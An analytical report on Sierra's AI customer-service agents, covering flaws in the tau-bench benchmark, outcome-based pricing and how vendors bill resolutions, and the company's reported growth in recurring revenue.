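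Because of how the researchers chose the tasks, the agent's average success rate was 50% with simulated customers. It was 45% with the American participants, but the averages were close partly because the simulation's errors in opposite directions offset each other. The agent succeeded with people 31% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five simulated attempts, and only 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated attempts.

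Some of the difference on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), so some of those tasks were likely easier than they looked. Chance is a weaker explanation for the fall from 60% to 39%.

The agent also served some people worse than others. It succeeded in 51% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52% and 33%, although the second group had only 22 participants. Differences between the four countries' younger participants were small and not statistically significant. A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers could not detect a gap like the one between dialects.

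The causes of failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people. In 62% of the failed human conversations, they blamed the participant, who might have misunderstood the instructions or followed only part of them. Real customers have no instructions to follow and usually know what they want, so GPT-4o might do better with them than the 45% suggests.

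Scores also depend on which model plays the simulated customer. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, the success rate was 67% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. That difference is slightly larger than the gap between the highest and lowest retail scores of the four 2026 models in the table above, so a score is hard to interpret unless the tester names the model that played the customer.

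The study used one agent from 2024 and one kind of business, and newer agents may cope better with unclear customers. Yao and colleagues partly anticipated the criticism in 2024, when they conceded that a simulated customer may reason or remember poorly but argued that real customers also vary in skill and a good agent should handle them all. That is a fair reply about careless customers, but it doesn't address simulated ones who are unusually polite and precise. Seshadri and colleagues found polite phrases in 39% of simulated customers' messages, compared with 20% of real people's.

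### Wrong answer keys and missing failures

A benchmark can also mark a correct agent wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a public results page, warns that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answers in the key or contradictory policies. In March 2026, Sierra corrected tasks in all three older businesses, crediting an audit by Amazon and suggestions from others, including Anthropic.

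Some faults remained after the revisions. While preparing their Japanese version, Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were unsolvable or had an answer that depended on luck. In one, the customer wanted a trip of no more than three hours including layovers, but the trip in the answer key took seven and a half. In several others, the instructions didn't say which card to use, so an agent passed only if it happened to pick the card in the key. On the six airline tasks they repaired, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 28% to 78% in Japanese.

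Because of these faults, even a perfect agent would pass only the 90% of tasks that are sound, plus some of the rest by luck. The best airline and retail scores, in the high 80s, are already close to that limit, so a lead of a point or two doesn't show which model is better. More faults may remain, because the researchers mainly checked tasks that one model, GLM-5.2, had failed at least twice in three attempts.

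They also found a fault in how tau-bench's software averaged the results. The software treated an empty reply or a garbled tool call as a technical breakdown, retried the task up to three times, and left the attempt out of the average if the problem persisted. If an agent succeeds 45 times, fails 5 times and gives an empty reply 100 times, it scores 90% when the empty replies are left out and 30% when they count as failures.

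The effect was largest for Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model that ended 75 of its 150 airline attempts with an empty reply. The standard method scored it at 93.3% on the airline tasks, the highest of any model compared. When Yano and colleagues counted empty and garbled replies as failures, its score fell to 28.7%. The correction made little difference to the strongest models, which seldom give empty replies. But a company choosing a small model to save money could have picked one that would often leave callers without an answer.

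### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Even a corrected success rate leaves out much of what a company needs to know about an agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton paper from February that was later revised, proposed twelve measures drawn from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover how consistently an agent behaves from one run to the next, how well it copes with changed conditions, how well its confidence predicts whether it is right, and how much harm its mistakes do.

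The researchers measure consistency of outcome by running a task several times, taking the success rate p, and computing (2p − 1)². The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time. Because an agent that always fails also scores 1, the measure is meaningful only alongside the success rate.

The researchers applied the measures to 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of the 26 airline tasks without known faults and at each task in GAIA, a test of general research and file handling. In further runs, they reworded the instructions or made tools fail 20% of the time.

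Over about two years of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on tau-bench and almost none on GAIA. Even recent models often failed tasks they had completed on another attempt. Most handled broken tools well, but many still did worse when a request was reworded, which is a serious weakness in customer service, where customers phrase things differently. The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

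The airline results come from only 26 tasks, so one task moves a score by almost four points. The researchers also ran the models without the supervisors and coded checks that Sierra puts around its own. Those safeguards might have stopped some of the wrong refunds.

How much this matters depends on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues contrasted coding assistants, whose output a programmer reviews, with customer-service chatbots, whose mistakes go straight to the customer. They concluded that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

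### What a high score tells a company about its own callers

Sierra sells customer-service agents, and it also wrote the best-known test of them and runs the test's public rankings. Sierra's *𝜏-Bench leaderboard* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Qwen have cited results from the test when releasing models. Sierra benefits if the test is difficult, because low scores for bare models can give companies a reason to pay someone to build safeguards around them. There is little sign that this interest has distorted the results. The code is public, outsiders have found and corrected many faults, and the Princeton researchers, who have no agents to sell, also found inconsistent behavior.

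The scores above are for language models that Sierra's competitors can also use, not for Sierra's finished product. Higher scores therefore show that the technology is improving, but not that Sierra's agents are better than a rival's.

Another drawback of public tasks is that developers can train models on them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, openly trained on all 165 original tasks and then tested their models on tau2-bench, which keeps the same shop and airline but changes the tools and rules. Other developers may do something similar without disclosing it, in which case a high score would partly reflect practice on familiar material. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test in its overall index with a workflow test whose tasks are private.

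A company choosing an agent has good reason to reject a model that scores poorly. A high score means that the model can keep track of a conversation, use tools and apply a written policy in an invented business. The company's own results could be better, because many callers want something simpler than Mei Davis did, or worse, because its policies may be longer and its callers harder to understand. The benchmark also gives every failure the same weight, whether the agent leaves out a tracking number or refunds $5,000 to the wrong card.

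To learn how the agent handles its own callers, the company has to test it many times on the company's own requests and rules, with real people playing at least some of the customers. If the agent handles 300 representative refunds without an error, the company can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, because an agent with a 1% error rate would get through all 300 without a mistake only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 refunds without an error, and a company that issues 100,000 refunds a month could still make up to 100 mistakes a month.

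Someone has to check each of those refunds against the order records, as tau-bench does. The resolution rates companies report for agents in use can't replace this check, because an agent can finish a conversation without human help and still give the customer the wrong refund.

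## From December 2024: charging for outcomes

Sierra usually charges a fee when its AI agent resolves a request on its own, and nothing when the agent passes the request to a human. Taylor described these terms in a 2025 interview with The Verge, which Morgan quoted in *Is Bret Taylor’s Sierra Showing Salesforce How to Sell AI Agents?* This is a form of outcome-based pricing, in which a company pays for a defined result, such as a solved problem, a sale or a subscriber who decides not to cancel.

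### Paying per user, per use or per outcome

Most business software has been sold by the seat, meaning the customer pays a regular fee for each employee with access. Zendesk's *Pricing for the #1 AI customer service solution* lists a popular plan at $115 per employee per month, paid yearly. The seller earns more when the customer hires, and gets paid even for employees who never log in.

An AI agent that works well reduces the number of employees who need seats. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Aisling O'Reilly, head of pricing at the software company Intercom, which makes the agent Fin, gave the example of a company with 1,000 support staff that might eventually need only 200 seats. Intercom would then lose revenue because its agent had succeeded.

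At $115 a month, that reduction would cut the seller's yearly income from $1.38 million to $276,000. At $1.50 per resolution, the seller would need 736,000 resolutions a year to replace the lost $1.1 million. That is about four per working day for each of the 800 people no longer employed, and support staff normally handle far more. A seller that charges for resolutions can therefore earn more from replacing staff than it loses in seat fees.

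A seller can also charge for use, such as each conversation, each action the agent takes or each unit of computing. It then earns more when the agent is busy, even if the agent fails. A company that pays per outcome doesn't pay for failures, but its bill is harder to predict because it has to forecast both how many people will contact it and how many of them the agent will satisfy. Charging per outcome also complicates the seller's ARR, since this income varies from month to month.

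### Sierra's argument and its exceptions

Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, a blog post from December 2024, argued that older software companies can't wholeheartedly sell an agent that shrinks their seat revenue. It suggested that buyers ask those companies how much the seat bill will fall. Sierra doesn't sell seats and gets paid when its agent completes a task. The customer also saves money on that task, so both want the agent to complete more of them.

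The post already contained exceptions. Escalations were free "in most cases". Sierra suggested charging by the number of conversations, whatever the result, for an agent that only greets callers and directs them to the right department. It also distinguished a quick answer from a problem that would normally take a specialist 20 minutes on the phone, which implies the two can have different prices.

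Sierra returned to the subject in June 2026 with *Outcomemaxxing*, which named two conditions for charging by outcome. The software must be highly autonomous, because if people still do most of the work, the customer is buying a tool and should pay by the seat or by use. The result must also be clearly attributable to the software, or the two sides will argue endlessly about who achieved it.

Sierra took this scheme from Madhavan Ramanujam's book *Charging for Intelligence*. OpenAI's developer service, for example, works autonomously, but OpenAI charges for use because no one can tie a particular sale to a particular model request. Sierra considers its own agents high on both autonomy and attribution, but it wrote that it is "not dogmatic" and charges for consumption where that suits the problem. It has not disclosed how much of its revenue comes from each kind of charge, so readers should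 not assume that all of it depends on successful outcomes.

Sierra also pointed to the stock market. From December 2024 to May 2026, the S&P 500 rose about 30% while a fund of cloud-software companies fell about 15%. This suggests that investors have become less confident in older software companies, but pricing may not be the reason, since AI could threaten those companies' products regardless of how they charge for them.

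### What counts as a resolution

Sierra says it agrees the criteria for each outcome in advance with the company that buys the agent, but it has not published any contract's criteria. *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?* (2026), from My AskAI, which sells a competing product, says Sierra bills only for outcomes the customer explicitly confirms during the conversation. Sierra's posts don't support this, because they refer to an agreement with the company that buys the agent.

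Three of Sierra's rivals publish detailed rules. The table covers ordinary support requests in late 2026 and includes Decagon, a startup that competes directly with Sierra, for comparison.

| Seller | Price | When silence counts as a resolution | What the company gets free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 per outcome | After 24 hours, if Fin gave an answer | Ordinary escalations |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2 per resolution | After 2 hours in messaging or 10 minutes by phone, if both sides have exchanged at least two turns | Escalations and conversations that end in negative feedback |
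| Zendesk | $1.50 if bought in advance, otherwise $2 | After 72 hours, if a language model judges the request settled | Escalations and cases the model cannot confirm |
| Decagon | Not public | No published time limit | Escalations, on per-resolution contracts |

The differences matter most when a customer gives up. If someone asks why a bill has gone up, gets a useless answer and closes the window, Fin charges $0.99 unless it detects the frustration and escalates. Sher describes a harsher case in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. A customer asks for a human, but the company has set Fin to collect some details first. If the customer stops replying before supplying them, Fin still counts a resolution and charges for it.

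When Salesforce launched its Help Agent, it promised not to charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". But *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* reports that, according to Salesforce executive Prasad Raje, the company can't see why someone closed a tab. If the conversation was long enough and the customer neither complained nor asked for a human, Salesforce counts it as a success and bills $2, even if the customer left angry.

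Zendesk has the strictest of these rules. It waits three days, then uses a language model to assess from the conversation whether the agent satisfied the request. If the model can't confirm that, Zendesk labels the conversation "contained" and doesn't charge. TechRadar reported in May 2026 that Zendesk would verify every resolution independently, but Zendesk supplies the model, so the seller is still evaluating its own work. Zendesk had already used AI to evaluate conversations without customer feedback under the pricing it introduced in August 2024.

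A repeat call the next day is harder to detect. Fin cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, even in a later billing period, but its rules don't provide for this if the customer starts a new conversation or phones instead. Salesforce has a ten-minute limit for calls, so a call the next day is probably a new session, for which it could charge another $2. Zendesk's longer wait would catch a reply the next day, but its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, which covers the earlier rules, treated one person's visits through different channels as separate interactions. To catch all of these repeats, the company must match conversations by customer and subject in its own records.

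Some requests would have been resolved without any help. For example, a customer asks where a parcel is, the agent replies that it will arrive today, and it does. All three published rules allow a charge for this, which is often reasonable because the customer might otherwise have phoned an employee at a cost of $10. The company wastes money only if the customer would otherwise have waited without contacting anyone. A convenient agent will attract some such conversations, so a company can pay for many resolutions without a matching fall in calls to its staff.

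Saved subscribers are the hardest outcome to attribute to the agent, and Sierra lists them among the outcomes it charges for. Suppose 10,000 people start to cancel a subscription, the agent offers each a discount, and 3,000 stay. At a hypothetical fee of $10 per saved subscriber, Sierra would earn $30,000. But some people who start to cancel change their minds even without a discount.

The company can find out how many would have stayed anyway by keeping a random holdout group away from the agent. If 20% of that group stay without an offer, about 2,000 of the 3,000 would have stayed without one too. The company has then paid $30 for each of the 1,000 subscribers the agent really saved, and has given 2,000 people a discount they didn't need. Without a holdout group, neither side can know how many the agent saved, however carefully they define the outcome.

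### How rivals changed their prices

Decagon argued against Sierra's approach the same month Sierra published it. In *Pricing the AI Agent Economy*, Jiang (2024) wrote that Decagon offers pricing per conversation or per resolution, but most of its customers choose a fixed price per conversation. They can forecast the bill, and they don't have to argue about whether a conversation was resolved if the person left upset. Decagon charges more per resolution than per conversation because it earns nothing from escalations when it charges per resolution.

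Salesforce has moved toward Sierra's approach in stages. It first charged $2 per conversation for Agentforce, its platform for building agents. In May 2025 it added Flex Credits, under which each ordinary action by the agent costs $0.10 (Salesforce, 2025). In July 2026 it introduced the Help Agent, a ready-made service agent that costs $2 per resolution.

Paying per outcome can cost more than paying per action when requests are easy to resolve. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* gives the example of a customer asking where an order is. The agent identifies the customer and retrieves the order, two actions that cost $0.20 in Flex Credits. The Help Agent costs $2 if it resolves the same question. The company pays for the two actions even when they fail, but the cost per success would reach $2 only if the agent failed nine times in ten. The higher price includes a prebuilt agent and data at no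 separate charge. A company with many simple requests and its own engineers may still do better paying per action.

Intercom kept Fin's price at $0.99 but widened what it charges for. It used to bill only when no human took part. It now also charges $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the business using it designed to end with a human. Intercom explained that Fin often gathers information and updates other systems before passing a case, such as a disputed payment, to an employee for confirmation, and that the old billing didn't count this work. The reasoning is fair, since Fin has done what the business asked. But the business pays for both Fin and the employee, and a buyer comparing only the $0.99 price from one year to the next would miss the change.

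Even the seller can get the billing rules wrong. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a Fin customer posting as bosbeest (2025) questioned how Intercom bills for resolutions. Intercom replied that it had wrongly told customers at an event that a reply from an employee would cancel the charge. The charge stands unless the person being helped asks for more help.

List prices are also only a starting point for large contracts. Zendesk refers customers to its sales staff for the price of each tier. The $1.50 and $2 rates were on Zendesk's public pricing page in September, according to *How Much Does Zendesk AI Cost in 2026?* (Abbas, 2026), written for Macha, a competitor. *G-Cloud 15 Zendesk Software Pricing* (2026), a January price list from the British reseller Route 101, shows the usual volume discount. The price fell from £1.14 per resolution for the first 100 a month to £0.79 above 5,000.

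Many sellers also require or reward a commitment to buy a minimum number of resolutions, which weakens the promise that a company pays only for success. If a company commits to 100,000 resolutions a year at $1.50 each and the agent achieves 70,000, it may pay $45,000 for resolutions that never happened. Intercom lets its large customers spread a commitment over a whole year, which helps businesses such as a tax firm whose customers mostly call in April.

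Sierra does not publish its prices, and outside estimates are weak evidence. My AskAI gives an anecdotal range of $2 to $3 per resolution for both Sierra and Decagon. Aissist, another competitor, lists a lower estimate for Decagon, about $1.50, and attributes it to the research firm Sacra. Even an accurate average would hide the difference between a password reset and a mortgage application. Aissist also cites data from the software-purchasing firm Vendr on Decagon's whole contracts, which have a median of $432,750 a year and range from $105,000 to $923,183.

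### What a company saves

All figures in this example are illustrative. A company receives a million contacts a year, which its staff handle at a cost of $10 each. It then buys an agent that resolves 60% of them at $1.50 each. Each row of the table changes one assumption from the row above.

| Situation | Contacts that staff handle | Staff cost | Agent fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agent | 1,000,000 at $10 | $10 million | None | $10 million |
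| The agent resolves 60% | 400,000 at $10 | $4 million | $0.9 million | $4.9 million |
| A tenth of those resolutions come back to a human | 460,000 at $10 | $4.6 million | $0.9 million | $5.5 million |
| The contacts left to humans cost $13 each | 460,000 at $13 | $6 million | $0.9 million | $6.9 million |

The saving falls from $5.1 million in the second row to $3.1 million in the last, though the agent's fees never change. The final step, which is easy to overlook, reflects that agents resolve the simpler requests first, so the ones left for staff take longer than average. If the 400,000 contacts that the agent couldn't resolve had always cost $13 each, the other 600,000 must have cost only $8 each for the average to be $10, so the agent saved $8 per resolved contact before fees, not $10.

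The company should worry more about false resolutions than about the fee. Negotiating the price down from $1.50 to $1 would save $300,000 a year, but preventing the 60,000 returns would save $780,000 in staff time. Refunding the fees for those returns would recover only $90,000.

These totals leave out the cost of setting up and supervising the agent. They also depend on the company spending less on staff as soon as the work declines. If it keeps the same number of employees, customers wait less, which may be worthwhile, but the company doesn't save on staff.

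### Whether the seller and the company want the same thing

Sierra's claim about shared interests holds when an agent detects that it has failed and escalates the conversation. Sierra has paid for the computing and earns nothing, so it has a direct reason to fix the problem. Under its per-conversation plan, Decagon gets the same fee whether or not the agent succeeds, so its incentive to fix the problem is keeping the client satisfied over the long term.

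The seller's and the company's interests diverge when the agent's failure is counted as a success. In the example above, a false resolution costs the company $13 in staff time, while the seller keeps $1.50 or, at worst, gives it back. The seller also gains if customers find it hard to reach a human, because it earns no fee when a case is escalated. And an agent that wrongly refunds $200 will probably satisfy the customer and earn the seller a fee.

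A flat price also favors easy work. If the seller earns $1.50 for resolving either a forgotten password or a disputed insurance claim, it will put its engineers on passwords. Charging more for difficult outcomes reduces this problem but creates more categories to argue about. No price per resolution rewards the seller for preventing requests. As Abbas observes of Zendesk, the seller earns nothing from a help page good enough to stop people from writing in.

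My AskAI, which charges for each request whether or not its agent succeeds, objects to charging for outcomes because the companies that buy an agent do much of the work that raises its resolution rate. When Edel Optics, one of its customers, connected the agent to its customer data, the rate rose from under 30% to more than 75%. On about 4,000 requests a month, that meant roughly 2,000 more resolutions, which would have cost an extra $3,000 a month at $1.50 per resolution. My AskAI has an interest in the comparison, but the arithmetic is right. Edel Optics would still gain from the improvement, because having staff answer 2,000 requests costs far more than $3,000, but it would have to share that gain with the seller.

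The most direct way for companies to protect themselves is an audit. Fin lets a company open every conversation it paid for, Zendesk records the reason for each classification, and Salesforce offers transcripts in a dispute. A company can check a random sample instead of reading them all. If it finds that 40 of 400 billed conversations were not resolved, the true share of unresolved conversations is probably between 7% and 13%. It also has to compare the sampled conversations with later calls and account records.

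A contract can also withhold payment if customer satisfaction falls below a threshold. Decagon's *Resolution-based pricing* recommends satisfaction scores as a check on sellers who are too quick to call a problem resolved. But the scores usually come from surveys, which customers who gave up may not answer, and the customer with the mistaken $200 refund will give a high score. A threshold is useful against rude or obstructive agents but should not replace the audit.

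Holdout groups work for ordinary support as well as for cancellations. The company could send a random 5% of contacts straight to its staff, then compare the share of people in each group who need help again within a week. This costs money, but it shows how much the agent contributes, including its effect on people who never complain. The seller may resist, since a holdout group reduces its billable volume and could show that its results are worse than its resolution rate suggests.

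The customer's last protection is the right to leave. Sierra argues that if it fails to deliver, it loses customers and its margin suffers. A large company that audits its results can credibly threaten to leave, but less credibly once it has dismissed the employees who used to answer the phones. Mansfield, who advises software buyers, recommends that Salesforce customers negotiate limits on the renewal price before signing the first contract.

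These measures make outcome pricing fairer but less simple. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* predicts haggling over definitions, and Sierra concedes that its method makes operations, contracts and accounting more complex than charging by seat or by use does. A company without the staff to check the count may be better off paying per conversation, because it can verify the number of conversations from its own records.

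### Who pays for the computing

Suppliers of language models charge mainly by the amount of text a model reads and writes. A seller could pass this cost to the buyer with a markup, but Dave Lynch, a vice president of engineering at Intercom, told Stripe that this turns every negotiation into an argument about the markup. With a fixed fee per resolution, the seller bears the cost. Constellation Research sees this as a main reason outcome pricing has spread, because buyers worry about unpredictable computing bills.

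The seller also has to cover the cost of conversations it can't charge for. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each conversation costs $0.30 in computing and the agent resolves 60% of conversations. The computing cost per resolution is $0.30 ÷ 0.6, or $0.50. If the seller charges $1.50 per resolution, it keeps $1, a margin of 67% before it pays its engineers and other staff.

If model prices halve, the margin rises to 83%. If they double, it drops to 33%, and the seller can't pass on the increase until the contract allows it. If the resolution rate falls from 60% to 40%, the computing cost per resolution rises to $0.75 and the margin falls to 50%. Difficult customers reduce the seller's margin because they use more computing and produce fewer fees.

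Cheaper models don't necessarily make conversations cheaper. Sierra's agents use far more models per message than they did in 2024, which has probably used up some of the savings on each model. With the newer speech models, at ten times the computing cost, the seller in the example would spend $5 to earn $1.50.

Sierra expects to benefit as models get cheaper. It argues that the price of software sold as a markup on computing will fall as computing gets cheaper, while a processed insurance claim keeps its value to the insurer. That value sets the most an insurer would pay, but the price also depends on competition. If every seller's costs fall, one of them can charge less. My AskAI already charges about $0.10 to $0.15 per request.

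Fin's pricing history gives Sierra's view some support. Intercom charged $0.99 per resolution when it launched Fin in 2023, and the list price is the same in 2026, despite cheap competitors and the wider definition of an outcome. Large customers may have negotiated discounts that the list price doesn't show. Sierra's prices may also hold steady if companies believe its agents make fewer costly mistakes, or if switching sellers would mean rebuilding and retesting everything.

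A fixed fee also gives Sierra a reason to choose the cheapest model that still produces a billable resolution. This is efficient if the contract measures quality well, and the client then has no reason to care which model did the work. But if the contract measures only whether the customer stopped asking for help, Sierra could save money with a weaker model while the client pays for the extra mistakes.

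## November 2025 to October 2026: from $100 million to $400 million in recurring revenue

Sierra's annual recurring revenue (ARR) roughly quadrupled in the year before the November 2026 round. Almost every figure for that growth comes from Sierra or Taylor, and Sierra has published no audited accounts.

In November 2025, Taylor said ARR had reached $100 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier, according to Sources' *Sierra's revenue flex*. Sierra also announced the milestone, which it said came seven quarters after the February 2024 launch. Sierra's *Year two in review*, dated 6 February 2026, put ARR at over $150 million and said the company had added $50 million of ARR in a single quarter for the first time.

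The date when Sierra reached $200 million is harder to establish. When Sierra announced its previous round on 4 May, SiliconANGLE still reported $150 million, a figure three months old. On 31 August, Sierra wrote in a post about its new finance chief that it had reached $200 million in nine quarters. Nine quarters from the launch is about May, and Sacra's company profile, *Sierra*, also gives May.

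Taylor announced the latest increase on 30 October in a post titled "Our customers' ambition is accelerating our growth". ARR passed $400 million that week, according to the summary on *Bret Taylor*, Sierra's page listing his posts. Sierra had added more than $150 million in the third quarter, more than in the whole of the previous year.

There is little outside evidence to check these figures against. A source told Forbes that Sierra was on track to exceed $100 million in annualized revenue by January 2026, according to the headline in Ben's Bites' *A look at Bret Taylor's AI agent startup Sierra*. Sierra announced the milestone about two months before then. The source may have been cautious, or may have counted revenue earned while Sierra counted contracts signed, which reach a given total sooner. Sacra estimates $26 million for the end of 2024 and $130 million for the end of 2025. Both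 fit Sierra's account, but Sacra's other estimates match Sierra's announcements so closely that Sacra probably based them on those announcements.

### Three similar quarters and a much larger one

Sierra's third quarter probably ran from August to October. The February post has a photograph of staff at the "kickoff" for FY27, which suggests that the fiscal year starts in February. If so, ARR was about $250 million at the end of July, which is $400 million minus the $150 million added in the third quarter. The amounts below are rounded, since Sierra usually reports them as "over" a given figure.

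| Quarter | ARR at the end | Added | Growth in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | $150 million | $50 million | 50% |
| February to April 2026 | $200 million | $50 million | 33% |
| May to July 2026 | $250 million | $50 million | 25% |
| August to October 2026 | $400 million | $150 million | 60% |

If Sierra reached $200 million in the middle of May, a little of the growth belongs in the third row instead of the second. Either way, Sierra's percentage growth slowed until the summer, and then the company added three times as much recurring revenue in one quarter as in any of the previous three.

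A small part of that increase may have come from an acquisition. In July, Sierra announced that it was acquiring Takeoff, a startup whose revenue had grown from zero in January to "nearly 8 figures" (just under $10 million), according to a post listed by Sierra. If all of that entered Sierra's ARR in the third quarter, it would account for less than 7% of the $150 million. The rest could have come from many new customers, larger contracts with existing ones, or a few very large deals. Investors would want to know which, because growth from a few large deals is hard to repeat.

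### Why the growth rate cannot last

ARR doubled from $100 million to $200 million in about six months, then doubled again in about five. To turn a doubling time into a yearly rate:

yearly growth factor = 2^(12 ÷ months to double)

Recurring revenue first doubled in six months, which is a fourfold yearly rate, and then doubled again in five, which is about 5.3-fold a year, or 15% a month. The apparent acceleration depends on the May date, which is uncertain. The whole rise from $100 million to $400 million took a little over eleven months, a rate of about 4.4-fold a year.

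If Sierra's ARR kept growing 5.3-fold a year, it would reach $2.1 billion in October 2027, $11 billion in October 2028, $59 billion in October 2029 and $310 billion in October 2030. Taylor estimates that the global customer service market is worth roughly $400 billion a year, Quartz reported. Sierra's ARR would exceed the whole market around the end of 2030.

Growth will slow long before then, partly because the same amount of new business is a smaller percentage of a larger company. If Sierra added $150 million every quarter, as it did in its best one, ARR would reach $1 billion in October 2027. It would grow 150% in the first year and 60% in the second.

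Even a steady $150 million a quarter would require a lot of hiring. Sierra had about 300 employees in November 2025, and Taylor told Sources that it could at least double that number in the following year. Sacra notes that Sierra assigns engineers to work with each customer. Ghostwriter is meant to reduce that work. The third-quarter results may be an early sign that it does, but a few big sales could also explain them.

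In September 2025, Taylor said that fast growth to $20 million or even $100 million is only loosely correlated with reaching $1 billion, according to an interview summary in TBPN Digest (2025). He thought the link was weakest when a startup had subsidized its early sales or sold to a narrow niche. Sierra has since grown well past $100 million, and its customers span banking, health insurance, retail and telecommunications, so his concern about niches hardly applies to it. Outsiders can't check whether Sierra discounted its early contracts.

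### How companies count ARR

Software companies traditionally calculate annual recurring revenue (ARR) by adding up the yearly fees in their signed contracts. If a customer signs for $1.2 million a year, ARR rises by $1.2 million. Many AI startups have no such contracts, because their customers pay by the month or for what they use. These startups often multiply a good month's revenue by twelve.

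Taylor told Sources that Sierra uses the same traditional contract model as Salesforce. Its contracts last at least 12 months and often several years. It bills each year in advance, and customers have 30 days to pay after signing. He argued that this makes Sierra's $100 million in recurring revenue worth more than the same amount at a startup whose users can leave at any time.

One customer's contract gives this some support. Liberty Global, which owns European phone and cable companies, signed a three-year contract with Sierra, according to Telecompaper's *Liberty Global picks Sierra AI platform for customer contact*. Taylor's reasoning is also sound as far as it goes. A customer disappointed with a pay-as-you-go product can stop paying within a month, while one with a yearly contract still owes the rest of the year.

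But the same contracts delay the drop in ARR when customers are unhappy. A company that decides in March that it regrets buying Sierra's agents may still count toward ARR until the following January. If it were a monthly customer, Sierra and its investors would see the loss in April.

Taylor also had a reason to present the number favorably, since he said he wanted recruits and potential customers to know that Sierra was ahead. The total can change a great deal depending on how ARR is defined. OpenAI's ARR figure fell from about $70 billion to $50 billion in a revision that partly reflected different accounting, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026).

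### Billing in advance for results that haven't happened

Taylor's account is hard to reconcile with the outcome-based pricing that Sierra advertises. Sierra can't send an exact bill in advance because no one knows how many problems an agent will solve over the coming year.

The most likely explanation is that Sierra's customers commit to a minimum purchase, which many sellers of AI agents require or reward. Under such a contract, a company pays up front for a certain number of outcomes, the agent delivers them over the year, and Sierra bills separately for any more. That would make the ARR reliable, since the customer owes the minimum even if the agent fails.

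Alternatively, the payment could be a deposit, with Sierra returning or carrying over any part that the agent's results don't cover. Sierra would then charge only for results, as promised, but its ARR would be a forecast. The same revenue can't be both guaranteed and dependent on results. Charging per conversation, which Sacra says Sierra does for routine requests, doesn't guarantee revenue either, because the number of conversations varies.

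Sierra's posts on the $100 million, $150 million and $30 billion milestones do not explain how it counts outcome fees in its ARR. The closest explanation is in the Sources article, which describes "contracted revenue", suggesting that Sierra counts committed minimums. That description is a journalist's paraphrase from when ARR was a quarter of its present size, and it does not make clear whether Sierra also counts expected use above the minimum.

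### One customer, four totals

In November 2026, the insurer Guardian announced that Sierra's agents would handle about a million dental calls a year (Dina, 2026, *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents*). As an invented example, suppose another customer has the same number of calls and pays $1.50 per resolution.

The customer introduced the agent gradually in its first year, and the agent resolved 300,000 calls, including 72,000 in the busiest month. The customer now signs a second-year contract for at least 400,000 resolutions, and Sierra forecasts that the agent will resolve 60% of the million calls.

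| Basis for ARR | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Past twelve months | 300,000 × $1.50 | $450,000 |
| Committed minimum | 400,000 × $1.50 | $600,000 |
| Forecast for the next twelve months | 600,000 × $1.50 | $900,000 |
| Busiest month times twelve | 72,000 × $1.50 × 12 | $1,296,000 |

The highest total is almost three times the lowest, and a seller could defend any of the totals. The customer has to pay only the $600,000 minimum, which is a third less than Sierra will earn if the forecast is right. If the agent does no better than in its first year, the forecast is $300,000 too high.

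How Sierra counts contracts that grow over time could also make a real difference to its total ARR, because it has signed many large companies recently. Liberty Global, for example, is introducing Sierra's agents at operators including Ziggo, Telenet and Virgin Media, on a schedule that depends on each market. If a contract like that had minimums of $1 million, $3 million and $5 million over its three years, the seller could report ARR of $1 million at signing, the $3 million average, or the $5 million it expects by the end.

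Sierra's revenue could well exceed $400 million if that figure consists of first-year minimums. If it includes forecasts or final-year amounts, Sierra may never collect some of it.

### The figures Sierra has not published

Morgan (2025), in *Bret Taylor’s Agentforce Competitor Sierra Hits $100M In Revenue*, credited Sierra with setting a higher standard for transparency, because Salesforce reports the revenue from its own agents inside a broader category. That criticism of Salesforce is fair, but Salesforce publishes audited revenue and profit for the whole company, while Sierra has published one measure of its size and has not defined it.

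Recognized revenue is the amount a company has earned by delivering its service. If a customer pays $1.2 million in January for the year, the seller recognizes about $100,000 a month or, in some contracts, recognizes revenue as the agent does the work. Dividing the average ARR in each quarter above by four and adding the results gives a rough estimate of $210 million in revenue for the twelve months to October 2026, little more than half of the $400 million in ARR. The true figure is lower if Sierra counts contracts before the agents go live, and higher if customers use much more than their minimums and Sierra leaves the excess out of ARR.

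Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, such as language models and phone lines. On $400 million of revenue, an 80% margin leaves $320 million for research, sales and profit, while a 50% margin leaves $200 million. Sacra warns that Sierra's hands-on approach may reduce its margins. Even a published margin would be hard to interpret without knowing how the company records the cost of engineers who set up customers' agents. Recording it as a sales or research expense, rather than a cost of serving customers, makes the margin look better.

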